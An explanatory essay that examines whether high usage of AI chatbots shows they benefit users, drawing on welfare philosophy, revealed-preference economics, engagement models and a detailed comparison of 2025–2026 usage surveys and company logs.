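# Does widespread use of AI show that it does people good? What usage surveys can and cannot tell us

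## The argument from use to benefit and what it assumes

More than a billion people use AI tools, including chatbots that answer questions and draft text, assistants that write code, and companion apps that keep up a conversation. Researchers count these people through surveys and company logs, where "use" means only that someone has turned to a tool, whether ever, in the past week or every day. These counts don't show whether the tools do people any good. Economists and philosophers were debating the general question of what people's choices show about their welfare long before chatbots existed.

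Many people go straight from the number of users to the benefit. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. People choose to use AI tools, and go on choosing them.
2. People choose what is good for them.
3. So AI tools are good for the people who use them.

The argument is better than it may look. A restaurant that has filled its tables every night for ten years probably serves decent food, and a newcomer to the town does well to follow the crowd. But a betting shop may also be full every night without doing its customers any good. Step 1 can mostly be checked by counting. Nearly all the dispute is about step 2, which treats two claims as one: that people's choices show what they prefer, and that what they prefer is good for them.

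### What "benefit" can mean

A tool benefits a person if it leaves them better off overall than they would have been without it. Philosophers usually explain "better off" in one of three ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes all three and the standard objections to them.

For a hedonist, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who held the simplest version, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy, such as writing a great novel. They stay on it for the rest of their lives without knowing it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things as well as feel that they have done them.

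Desire theorists hold that what is good for people is getting what they want. A person on the experience machine only seems to write a novel, so their desire to write one goes unmet. Economists took to these theories because choices can be observed, while pleasure is hard to measure. But satisfying some desires seems worthless. Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for itself every morning and causes quite severe suffering in anyone who skips a dose. An addict satisfies a strong desire every day, yet it is hard to see what the addict has gained. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, while others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

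On an objective list theory, things such as knowledge, friendship or health are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. Critics find this elitist. One compromise is that the items count only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

These theories often agree, and then it hardly matters which one a researcher holds. They disagree about cases like a student who hates writing and has a chatbot produce an essay. The student has a more pleasant evening and gets the essay they wanted, but learns less than they would have by writing it. A hedonist has to weigh the relief now against any trouble later, while a list theorist immediately counts the lost knowledge as a loss. A researcher who measures only satisfaction is assuming an answer to this dispute, perhaps without meaning to.

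On all three theories, whether a tool benefits someone also depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without it. Suppose someone spends an hour with a companion chatbot and ends up in a mood of 7 out of 10. If they would otherwise have lain awake at 5, the chatbot helped. If they would otherwise have phoned a sister and ended up at 8, it did not help, even though the hour was pleasant and they would say so in any survey. Likewise, a chatbot's medical answer may be better than no answer but worse than a nurse's.

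### From choices to preferences, and from preferences to welfare

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the first half of step 2 its classic form in 1938. Earlier economists had explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Samuelson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, proposed defining preference by choice instead, without mentioning mental states. In its simplest form, this idea, called revealed preference, holds that a person who picks X when Y was also available counts X as at least as good as Y. The theory also requires consistency, so someone who picks X over Y should not pick Y over X on another occasion when both are available. On this view, a person who opens a chatbot when a search engine is one click away has revealed something about how the two compare.

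Taken strictly, though, the approach gives no support to step 3. If "prefers" just means "chooses", then "a billion people prefer to have AI" only restates the usage figures. To bear on benefit, "prefers" has to mean something more, such as a judgement about what is better, and then we need evidence that a given choice expresses that judgement. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised this problem, first in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* attributes to him the argument that talk of "revealing" assumes an inner state for behaviour to reveal. Whether behaviour does reveal that state is then an open empirical question.

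People's choices often do not show what they prefer. In one example from the literature, a polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. The two choices break the consistency rule, but there is nothing wrong with the guest, who likes apples in both cases and declines the last one out of politeness. An observer who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that the guest preferred to go without fruit.

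Sen broadened the criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977), arguing that economists used a single ranking of options to describe a person's choices, express their interests and measure their welfare. Real people also choose out of duty, loyalty or concern for others. A nurse who freely takes an extra shift for a sick colleague may be worse off for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes that preference cannot correspond closely to both choice and welfare. If it includes everything that moves people to act, it is no longer a guide to their own good, but limiting it to their own good leaves much of their behavior unexplained.

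Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, gave up the claim that welfare consists in satisfied preferences and kept the weaker claim that preferences are evidence of welfare. This evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concluded that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are poor evidence of what will benefit people. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objected that the weaker claim is not enough, because someone still has to show that people's preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of their welfare.

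That objection matters a good deal for AI. On the evidential view, usage figures may be an accurate guide to benefit, but someone has to check them against separate evidence. Some philosophers still hold that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for one such view. But it counts only informed preferences, so even on that theory a choice made in ignorance does not show whether the person benefited.

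### Why users deserve a hearing

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic reason for leaving people to their own choices, which is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and care more about how their own lives go. A plumber who uses a chatbot to draft quotes knows how long they used to take, how that affected the plumber's evenings, and whether customers complain about the new ones. A professor with a theory of technology doesn't know these things. If the plumber still uses the tool after a year, that is real evidence that it does the plumber good.

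The argument from use to benefit is strongest where results come quickly and the user can see them. Mill proposed ranking pleasures by asking "competent judges", people who have experienced both kinds. Similarly, an adult who wrote reports for twenty years before chatbots arrived can compare the two ways of working, but a twelve-year-old who has never written a page without one has no basis for comparison.

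When outsiders decide which of a person's wishes count, paternalism is hard to avoid. There is also no easy way to work out what someone would want if they were calm, fully informed and free of mistakes in reasoning.

The economist Robert Sugden defends choice on different grounds. He argues that people have reason to want the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their preferences are unstable or confused. On this view, an adult who values having a chatbot on their phone does not have to prove that it raises their well-being. This is a serious reason not to take tools away from people, but it does not establish step 3. Someone could accept Sugden's whole argument, conclude that access to AI is worth having, and still not know whether using it makes people's lives go better.

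### The conditions the inference needs

In more detail, Hausman and McPherson's two requirements mean that use is good evidence of benefit only if people choose freely, know the effects, have reasonably stable preferences and can act on them. If the claim is about people in general and not only users, their use must also leave others unharmed.

Ordinary circumstances can lead people to use AI without freely choosing it. An employer may tell staff to use an assistant and track whether they do. A search engine may put an AI summary above its links, making everyone who searches a "user" whether or not they wanted the summary. Other people's use can also create pressure. If every other applicant polishes their cover letter with a chatbot, the one who doesn't looks careless, so everyone uses one, and perhaps nobody is more likely to get the job than before. This can become a collective trap, in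 which each person sensibly uses a product because others do, even though they would prefer that nobody had it.

Ignorance is a larger problem, since many possible effects of AI are delayed or hidden. A person given a confident wrong answer about tax may not notice the mistake until the tax office writes to them. People may also not know what the alternatives are like. In a standard case against simple desire theories, an orphan raised in a monastery gets the chance to become a cook or a gardener outside. He stays a monk because he has no idea what either life is like. His choice is free and sincere, but it is very weak evidence that the monastery is the best place for him.

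Using something can also change people's preferences. People pick up tastes from habit, from their parents and from imitating others. Someone who rather enjoyed writing letters may, after a year of having a chatbot write them, find it unbearable to start one alone. They would have called this a loss before the year began, but would now pay to keep the tool. It is not obvious which judgment should count. Such changes can also be for the better, as when people acquire a taste for exercise or difficult music.

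The fourth condition is self-control. A person has a self-control problem if they use something more than they would choose to on reflection. Such a person can choose freely, with full knowledge, and still end up worse off. Suppose an hour with a chatbot late at night gives 3 units of enjoyment now and takes away 4 units tomorrow, through tiredness and undone work. The user knows this but gives tomorrow only half weight. At the moment of choice the hour seems worth 3 − 2 = +1, so they take it. With both days weighted equally, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1.

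The same person would decide differently the day before. The enjoyment and the harm would then both lie in the future, so both would get half weight. The hour would come to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the person would plan to skip it. This is why people set themselves time limits in the morning and override them at night. With these weights, the same reversal happens for any delayed harm between 3 and 6 units. Below 3, the person is just as impatient but isn't worse off overall, so impatience alone does not show that a tool is bad for anyone.

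Even patient people can end up worse off through a series of small choices that each seem worthwhile. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone wearing a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer may turn it up one notch, for $10,000 and a negligible increase in pain, but may never turn it down. Each turn seems worth the money, yet the wearer can end up in so much pain that they would gladly give back the whole fortune to return to zero. If handing one more small task to an AI tool slightly reduces a person's skill, a long run of reasonable decisions could also leave them worse off, though we would need evidence to know whether this happens.

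A person can benefit from a tool while placing a burden on others. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to turn three bullet points into two pages, which six colleagues then have to read. The choice to use the chatbot reveals a real private benefit, but the group may still be worse off. Usage figures don't count the six readers unless they also use a chatbot, perhaps to turn the pages back into bullet points, and then they appear only as new users.

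These conditions can hold for some uses of AI and fail for others, and the same monthly figure can include both. All of them easily hold for a tourist who uses a phone to translate a menu, but several may fail for a lonely person who talks to a companion app until two every morning.

### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that wanting something and enjoying it can occur separately, although we usually assume that people go back to what they enjoy. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. Yet the rats still made the normal facial movements of pleasure when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson argue that in addiction, wanting often grows while pleasure stays the same or fades.

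Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, applied the distinction between liking and wanting to chatbots. They define liking as the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting as the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in a four-week trial they found signs that the two had separated. Severe dependency is rare. In milder and more common cases, people overdo an activity and it pushes out sleep, exercise or company.

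A log of return visits is closer to a measure of wanting than of liking, while a rating given just after a conversation is closer to a measure of liking. This makes it hard for a hedonist to infer pleasure from usage data. A desire theorist has to decide whether satisfying a bare drive, like the one Parfit's drug creates, does anyone good.

### What a longer session can mean

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party host whose guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill it, because the guests may have loved the chips or may be hoping somebody will move the bowl so they can stop eating. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without hesitation. The paper turns this example into a mathematical model of people on online platforms. It assumes a platform that wants to make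 its users happy but can see only what they do.

Each user in the model has two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. The other is reflective and looks ahead, and its preferences are assumed to be the person's real ones. As the user goes through a stream of items, the impulsive side wants another after each one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Staying on the platform also means giving up W, the value per item of whatever else the user could be doing.

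A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough. Its expected length is 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net gain of v − W. In the second the user would like to stop but keeps going on impulse, for an expected p/(1 − p) items, each with a loss of W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

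If the second quantity would be negative, the reflective side does not open the app at all, and both are zero. The term p/(1 − p) makes sessions longer and benefit smaller. Setting W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8 shows how this works out:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected session (items) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

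A platform that adjusted its content and measured session length would see sessions grow steadily from 5 items to 10, and then the user would abruptly quit. Sessions are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them. Suppose the platform had instead improved the content so that the reflective side stayed interested for longer, with p staying at 0 and q rising to 8/9. Sessions would again last 9 items on average, but the benefit would be 9 instead of 1. Nobody can tell these two platforms apart from session length alone.

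Moreishness need not be bad, since gripping material is often also more worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues cover this case by letting v rise with p. If v = 2 + 0.8p in the example above, the benefit rises to 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 6 items, and then declines. A platform that pursued longer sessions would go past that point, to sessions of more than 13 items and a benefit of zero.

The model supports the argument from use more than it may seem to. On average, its users never do worse than if they had stayed away, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app and correctly estimates what a visit is worth. In this model, then, opening the app is evidence that people at least do not expect to lose by it, but how long they stay is very weak evidence of benefit. The late-night user in the arithmetic above lacked this protection because impatience governed the decision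 to start.

Kleinberg and colleagues had posts, tweets and videos in mind, and their argument applies only partly to chatbots. A chatbot that ends every reply by offering to do more gives its user a similar series of small decisions. But many people come with one question and just want the answer. For them, a better chatbot means a shorter visit, so a drop in time spent using it could be a good sign.

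The model also helps separate two questions that people tend to merge, whether a person's use is worthwhile on average and whether the last part of it is. Suppose someone spends four hours a day with a tool, and the first hour is worth 10 units more than its alternative, the second 5, the third 1, and the fourth −2. The total is 14, an average of 3.5 per hour, so the person would be worse off without the tool. But stopping after three hours would raise the total to 16. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) makes the same point about social media, a much-studied precedent: people can use a product more than they would like and still get substantial value from it. Evidence that people overuse a tool therefore doesn't show that it is bad for them overall, and a large total benefit is no reason to want more use.

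### How far popularity should move a belief

If use is fallible evidence of benefit, we should ask how strong it is. Suppose someone thinks a new tool is equally likely to be beneficial or useless. Suppose also that 60% of beneficial tools become popular, and that 40% of useless ones do too, helped by advertising, novelty and being preinstalled. Out of 100 tools of each kind, 60 beneficial ones and 40 useless ones would become popular. So 60% of the popular tools would be beneficial, and if the new tool becomes popular, the person should raise their estimate that it is beneficial from 50% to 60%.

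The numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence does depend heavily on how often products become popular without doing any good. If useless tools caught on only 5% of the time, popularity would raise the same belief to about 92% (60 out of 65). Usage figures cannot measure how often this happens. Larger user numbers do not solve this problem, because a billion users are stronger evidence than a million only to the extent that useless tools reach a billion less often than beneficial ones do.

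Comparing people who use AI with people who do not can mislead because of selection, which means that the groups differ because of who ended up in them and not because of the tool. If weekly chatbot users earn more than non-users, the chatbots may have helped, or people in well-paid office jobs may have taken them up first. Selection can also hide a benefit. If lonely people are the ones who seek out companion apps, the apps' users will look lonelier than everyone else even if the apps help them. Statistical adjustment for factors such as age and income removes some of the problem, but only for the differences that researchers measured.

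Randomised trials deal with selection directly. Researchers randomly assign one group to use the tool and another to go without it or use something else. In a large trial, the groups start out much alike in traits such as wealth, curiosity and loneliness, so researchers can credit a later difference between them to the tool. The second group's results estimate how the first would have fared without the tool or with the alternative, so the finding depends on what the second group did. A chatbot that helps people more than working alone may help them less than a human tutor, and a result after four weeks may not hold after four years.

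Trials often report results in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another and allow comparison between outcomes with no common unit, such as test scores and moods. Men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so a change of 0.1 SD would be about 7 millimetres. In the experiment that Allcott and colleagues describe, researchers paid one group to cut back on social media. That group used it for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group and reported well-being 0.09 SD higher. If well-being follows a bell curve, that difference would move a person from the middle of the population past about 4 people in every 100.

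## What surveys and company logs count as use

In the first half of 2026, pollsters' estimates of the share of American adults who use AI chatbots ranged from 49% to 65%. That gap is too wide for chance to explain, and much of it comes from how each pollster defined use. Anyone arguing that use shows benefit therefore needs to know those definitions.

### How a usage figure is made

A pollster has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions, what period to ask about and which products to name. Each decision can change the result by several percentage points.

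Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a standing panel of randomly selected adults. Of the 5,854 members invited to take the survey in February 2026, 5,119 did, a response rate of 87%. But most people whom Pew approaches never join the panel or later drop out, and counting them brings the rate down to 3%. The margin of error, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, covers only chance variation from random sampling, not the possibility that people willing to answer surveys for years are also more likely to try a chatbot. Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, but they can only do this for characteristics they know about.

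Two polls by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, suggest how much the sample can matter. In the online survey behind Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60% before weighting) had used an AI service in the past week. Three months later, Epoch and the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 members of a panel recruited by postal address, and the figure was 50%. The share of people using AI is very unlikely to have fallen by a sixth in that time.

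The wording of the question can matter even more. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 respondents several questions about AI in the same survey. Of these respondents, 49% said they ever use a chatbot, 60% said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 66% said they interact with AI at least several times a week. All three figures could be reported as the share of Americans who "use AI". For daily use, the figures were 24% for chatbots and 51% for AI in general. The question about AI in general had no "never" option; the lowest was "less often".

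### How "past week" can exceed "ever"

Some survey figures for chatbot use in the past week are higher than Pew's 49% for people who have ever used one, even though the "ever" figure should include all weekly users. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University survey of 1,505 adults, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. SSRS (2026), a survey company, got 52% for the past week in the same month as Pew's survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who have tracked use every quarter since 2024 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, had already measured it at 56% in late 2025.

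| Survey | Date | Ages | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Late 2025 | 18–64 | Uses generative AI, at work or outside it | 56% |
| SSRS | February 2026 | 18+ | Used an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 18+ | "Ever" uses an AI chatbot | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | 18+ | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | 18+ | Used a language model in the past week | 65% |
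| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | 18–64 | As above | 62% |

Bick and colleagues report more use than Pew because they leave out everyone over 64. In Pew's survey, only 23% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots, and that age group makes up a little under a quarter of American adults. Without them, Pew's 49% becomes roughly 57%, close to the 58% that Bick and colleagues report for the first quarter of 2026.

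Different survey dates account for part of the gap between Pew and Elon. SSRS repeated its survey in May, and its figure rose from 52% to 65% in three months. With about 1,000 people surveyed each time, chance could shift that 13-point rise by around 4 points either way, so use almost certainly grew. Whether it grew that fast is less clear, because Bick and colleagues found a rise of only 4 points between the first and second quarters.

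Elon's 65% doesn't necessarily confirm the SSRS figure, because both may well come from the same interviews. Elon's report and SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) give the same interview dates (May 14–18) and the same headline result, and cover the same seven named products. The two organisations also compare the 65% with different earlier figures. SSRS uses its own 52% from February 2026, while Rainie and Anderson use the 52% from early 2025 that Rainie (2025) reported in *Close encounters of the AI kind* as the share of adults who "now use" language models. If all these figures measured the same thing, use would have stayed flat for a year and then risen sharply. Bick and colleagues found steady growth throughout that year, so the 2025 figure is probably not comparable with the others.

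None of this explains why weekly use matched or exceeded "ever" use in February and March. Pew's wording is part of the reason. It asked "Do you ever use" a chatbot, which sounds more like a question about habits than "Have you ever used" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once last Tuesday has used it in the past week, but might reasonably answer "no" to Pew.

There are many such light users. In the Ipsos poll, 34% of weekly users had used AI on only one day, and 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Without the one-day users, the Ipsos figure falls to about 33% of all adults, close to the 34% Pew found use chatbots several times a week or more. The two polls therefore nearly agree on regular use and differ mostly over people who use AI so little that they may not think of themselves as users.

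The product list also matters. Pew asked one yes-or-no question that mentioned three chatbots as examples, whereas Ipsos gave people a list of services to tick. A list can jog the memory, and it can also bring in products that people would not have called chatbots. Pew asked about individual products too, which makes it possible to see where the surveys part ways:

| Product | Pew, ever use (February) | SSRS, past week (February) | Ipsos, past week (March) | Rainie and Anderson, past week (May) |
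|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 36% | 31% | 43% |
| Gemini | 24% | 26% | 21% | 38% |
| Copilot | 17% | 14% | 11% | 19% |

For ChatGPT, every weekly figure is below Pew's "ever" figure, as it should be. But the weekly figure for Gemini, Google's chatbot, was already level with Pew's "ever" figure in February and far above it by May. People may also use the name Gemini for AI features in Google's search engine and email. When Ipsos asked weekly Gemini users how they had reached it, 47% said they had seen an AI summary above ordinary search results, and only 39% said they had gone to Gemini and typed a question. People could give more than one answer, so some had done both.

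The surveys also give different figures for daily use. Pew found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily, including 4% who use them "almost constantly". Ipsos found that 16% of weekly users, or about 8% of adults, had used AI on six or seven days of the past week. An office worker who opens a chatbot every working day could truthfully tell Pew "about once a day" and tell Ipsos "2–5 days". By October 2026 Epoch AI had changed the top answer to "5 or more days", and its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that such changes may affect the results. Because the number of people counted as daily users can depend on the question, researchers who study heavy users need to say how they selected them.

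Pew changed the wording of its question between 2024 and 2026, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and the 33% who had included people who had tried one and given up. The 2026 wording should mostly exclude them, so current use may have grown by more than the 16 points between 33% and 49%. But in 2024 Pew put the question only to people who had heard of chatbots and counted the other 28% as non-users. If a few of them had in fact used one, the true 2024 figure was a little higher.

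### Use by default and use by order

Some of this use is not freely chosen. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT has chosen to use it, but someone who searches for a train time and gets an AI summary above the links has at most chosen to read the summary.

In Pew's survey, 60% said they read these summaries, 30% said they don't, and 10% were not sure. People who can't tell whether they have used the summaries have not revealed a preference for them. The 60% are more informative, since anyone can scroll past a summary, but reading the text at the top of a page takes much less commitment than opening an app.

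Much of the use of other AI products also starts inside another app or site. Of the weekly Copilot users in the Ipsos poll, 61% had encountered it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Teams, and 42% had gone to Copilot itself. For Meta AI, 55% had used it within WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and 21% had gone to its own site or app. The number of users can therefore rise because a company has added an AI button where more people will see it. These features may still be very useful, and people can easily ignore a button in Word.

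Even people who pay for an AI tool have not always chosen it. Ipsos found that 5% of adults pay for a Copilot subscription, slightly more than the 4% who pay for ChatGPT. But the question included Copilot "as part of Microsoft 365", the package that contains Word and Excel, so some of the 5% may have bought the package for those programs. Another 10% had Copilot through an employer or school.

Some employers go further and require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that everyone was now expected to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Surveys rarely separate this kind of use from the voluntary kind. Ipsos asked 373 people who had used AI for work who provided the tool. Their answers don't show whether the use was required, since an employer can pay for a tool that nobody has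 to use. A third had used only a service from their employer, 11% had used both that and their own, and half had used a personal subscription or a free service. This last group is the best evidence of choice at work, because an employer who requires staff to use AI will normally supply it, though people in the group may still feel pressure to keep up with colleagues.

Workplace figures vary even more than the general ones. In February 2026, Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. That same month, Gallup polled 23,717 employees and found that 50% used AI at work, though only 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked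 at firms that had adopted AI.

Surveys can report very different AI adoption rates for the same place and all be correct. If a town has one factory employing 900 people and nine shops employing ten each, and only the factory adopts AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but about 91% of workers are at a firm that has. If 400 of the factory's staff use it, about 40% of the town's workers use AI. Only the last figure measures how many people use the tool, so it matters which one a headline calls "adoption".

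### What company logs add

Logs avoid some of these problems because a company records what people do as they do it. The best-known study of logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which used OpenAI's records of consumer accounts. In July 2025, about 700 million accounts sent about 18 billion messages each week. The researchers had a language model sort a sample of messages by purpose so that no person had to read them.

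Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Programming made up about 4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection about 2%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The study excluded business accounts, so it probably understates work use.

The last two numbers are shares of messages, so they can look small next to survey figures, which are shares of people. Ipsos found that 37% of weekly users had at some time used AI for technical work such as maths or programming, and Pew found that 20% of chatbot users turn to one for emotional support or advice. If someone sends 98 messages about recipes and spreadsheets and two about a divorce, only 2% of their messages count as personal, even though those two may have done them more good, or more harm, than the rest.

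Surveys also define purposes differently. In Pew's survey, 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. A separate Elon survey, described on the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) page, found that 27% of adult internet users have "significant emotional or social interactions" with language models. That broader category includes people who ask for advice on important life issues or rehearse difficult situations. Many of them would probably not say they use a chatbot for companionship.

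A company's log normally ends when the user closes the window. If a chatbot helps someone write a letter disputing a bill, the log contains the letter but not the outcome of the dispute. Without the chatbot, the same person might have written a worse letter, asked a friend for help or paid the bill, but the log doesn't show this either. Surveys can tell us a little about the alternatives people had. In September 2025, Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 59% of adults had asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month and 87% had used a search engine, so at least 46% must have done both. Because these people knew of an alternative and could use it, their use of a chatbot is better evidence of preference. It is still unknown how well a search engine would have answered the questions they asked the chatbot.

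People who leave also disappear from the count. A service with 100 million weekly users in both January and June may have kept them all, or it may have lost 60 million and replaced them. In the second case, the June users would be mainly newcomers and people the tool suited, and a satisfaction survey that month would miss nearly everyone who had left disappointed. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of language-model users had completely abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed poorly. Some of them will have moved to a better one, but the figure suggests that people who stop using a product are too numerous to ignore.

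A company could follow everyone who opened an account in a given month and publish how many were still active a year later. A pollster could ask the same people both "Have you ever used a chatbot?" and "Do you use one now?", then subtract to find the share who had stopped. Pew asked one of these questions in 2024 and the other in 2026, so that share cannot be calculated from its figures.

### Why half of adults do not use chatbots

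If using a chatbot is evidence that it benefits the user, then declining to use one should be evidence too. About half of American adults don't use chatbots. In a February survey, Pew asked these non-users how much each of five possible reasons mattered, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Why don't people use chatbots?*

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
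| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Do not trust the accuracy | 45% | 30% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. Not using a chatbot may be the right choice for someone who has no need for one or who cares a lot about privacy.

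Non-use can be misleading too. More than half of non-users said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was at least a minor reason for not using one, and some of them might benefit if somebody showed them how. Others may lack interest because they have never tried one, which gives them little basis for judging it. People who had tried a chatbot and found that it didn't help would be better judges, but Pew's list of reasons had no option for them, so the survey mixes them with people who had never opened one.

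Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Users could therefore be healthier than non-users simply because they are younger.

### What a rise in use establishes

The series by Bick and colleagues is the firmest evidence of growth because its question and age range have stayed the same, so changes in wording can't explain the increase. The share of adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI rose every quarter, from 45% in the third quarter of 2024 to 62% in the second quarter of 2026.

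The question is also in the present tense ("Do you use Generative AI?"), so people who have stopped using AI should drop out of the count. The total keeps rising only if newcomers outnumber leavers. If most people lost interest after a few weeks, that would become harder as fewer people were left to try AI for the first time. The steady rise is therefore modest evidence that many people keep using it. They could be doing so because it benefits them, but also out of habit, because their work requires it or because an AI feature is always on the screen.

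A rise in the number of users does not show how much of their lives or work involves the tool. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption at work as widespread but shallow. In over 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. For over 40% of job tasks, at least 20% of workers use AI, but the share reaches half for under 3% of tasks.

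Using AI also doesn't mean approving of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, were also the most pessimistic about AI. In that group, 48% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. People with these views may still find a chatbot handy for homework or a job application. They could also be in a collective trap, where people use AI because others do but would prefer that nobody did, and usage figures would look the same in both cases.

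Growth in use is mainly evidence about the people who have just started. If use rises from 50% to 60% of adults, the new users either decided that AI was worth trying or were given it without asking. People who expected to gain most had good reason to start early, so the latest users may well gain less than the first. The average benefit per user could then fall as the number of users rises, even if every user is better off.

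## What users say AI does for them

Usage figures don't show how things have gone for users since they started using AI, but users can tell pollsters. Most say that AI helps them get things done, and far fewer say that it makes them happier. Many report good and bad effects at once.

### Large gains on tasks, small gains in happiness

Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 30% of American adults said that using chatbots helps their productivity. Only 8% said it helps their happiness and 5% that it hurts it, while 6% said it helps their relationships and 7% that it hurts them. These percentages look small partly because half of adults don't use chatbots and so never got the question. Dividing by 0.49, the share who do use them, turns 30% of adults into about 61% of users and 8% into about 16%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the answers of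 the 2,605 users directly:

| Does using chatbots help or hurt... | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| how productive you are | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| how informed you are | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| how creative you are | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| how happy you are | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| your relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

Most of the reported gains are modest. Only 21% of users said chatbots help their productivity a lot, and 4% said the same about their happiness.

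The same people answered every question, so even if everyone who felt happier also felt more productive, at least 45% of users reported feeling more productive but not happier. That is about three-quarters of those who felt more productive.

One explanation is that happiness depends on health, money, family and much else, so a tool that someone uses for ten minutes a day can't change it much. A small improvement could also go unnoticed. In the social media experiment described earlier, cutting back raised well-being by 0.09 SD, and hardly anyone could detect a change of that size in their own life. Users who said "neither" may therefore include some who gained slightly and some who lost slightly. Another possibility is that users don't keep the gain. An accountant who finishes a report in one hour instead of two may be given a second report to write.

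How good these results look depends on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist would look at happiness, where 16% of users say AI helped, 9% say it hurt, and most notice no difference. An objective list theorist, who counts knowledge and friendship as goods in themselves, would see a large gain in knowledge and, if anything, a slight loss in friendship. But people who have picked up a wrong answer also feel better informed, so the 58% figure for knowledge measures confidence as much as knowledge.

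Pew Research Center found that 36% of users enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, 38% somewhat, and 25% little or not at all. Low enjoyment doesn't count against chatbots, since tools like tax software can be useful without being enjoyable. But for the users who get little or no enjoyment, the value has to come from what the chatbot gets done.

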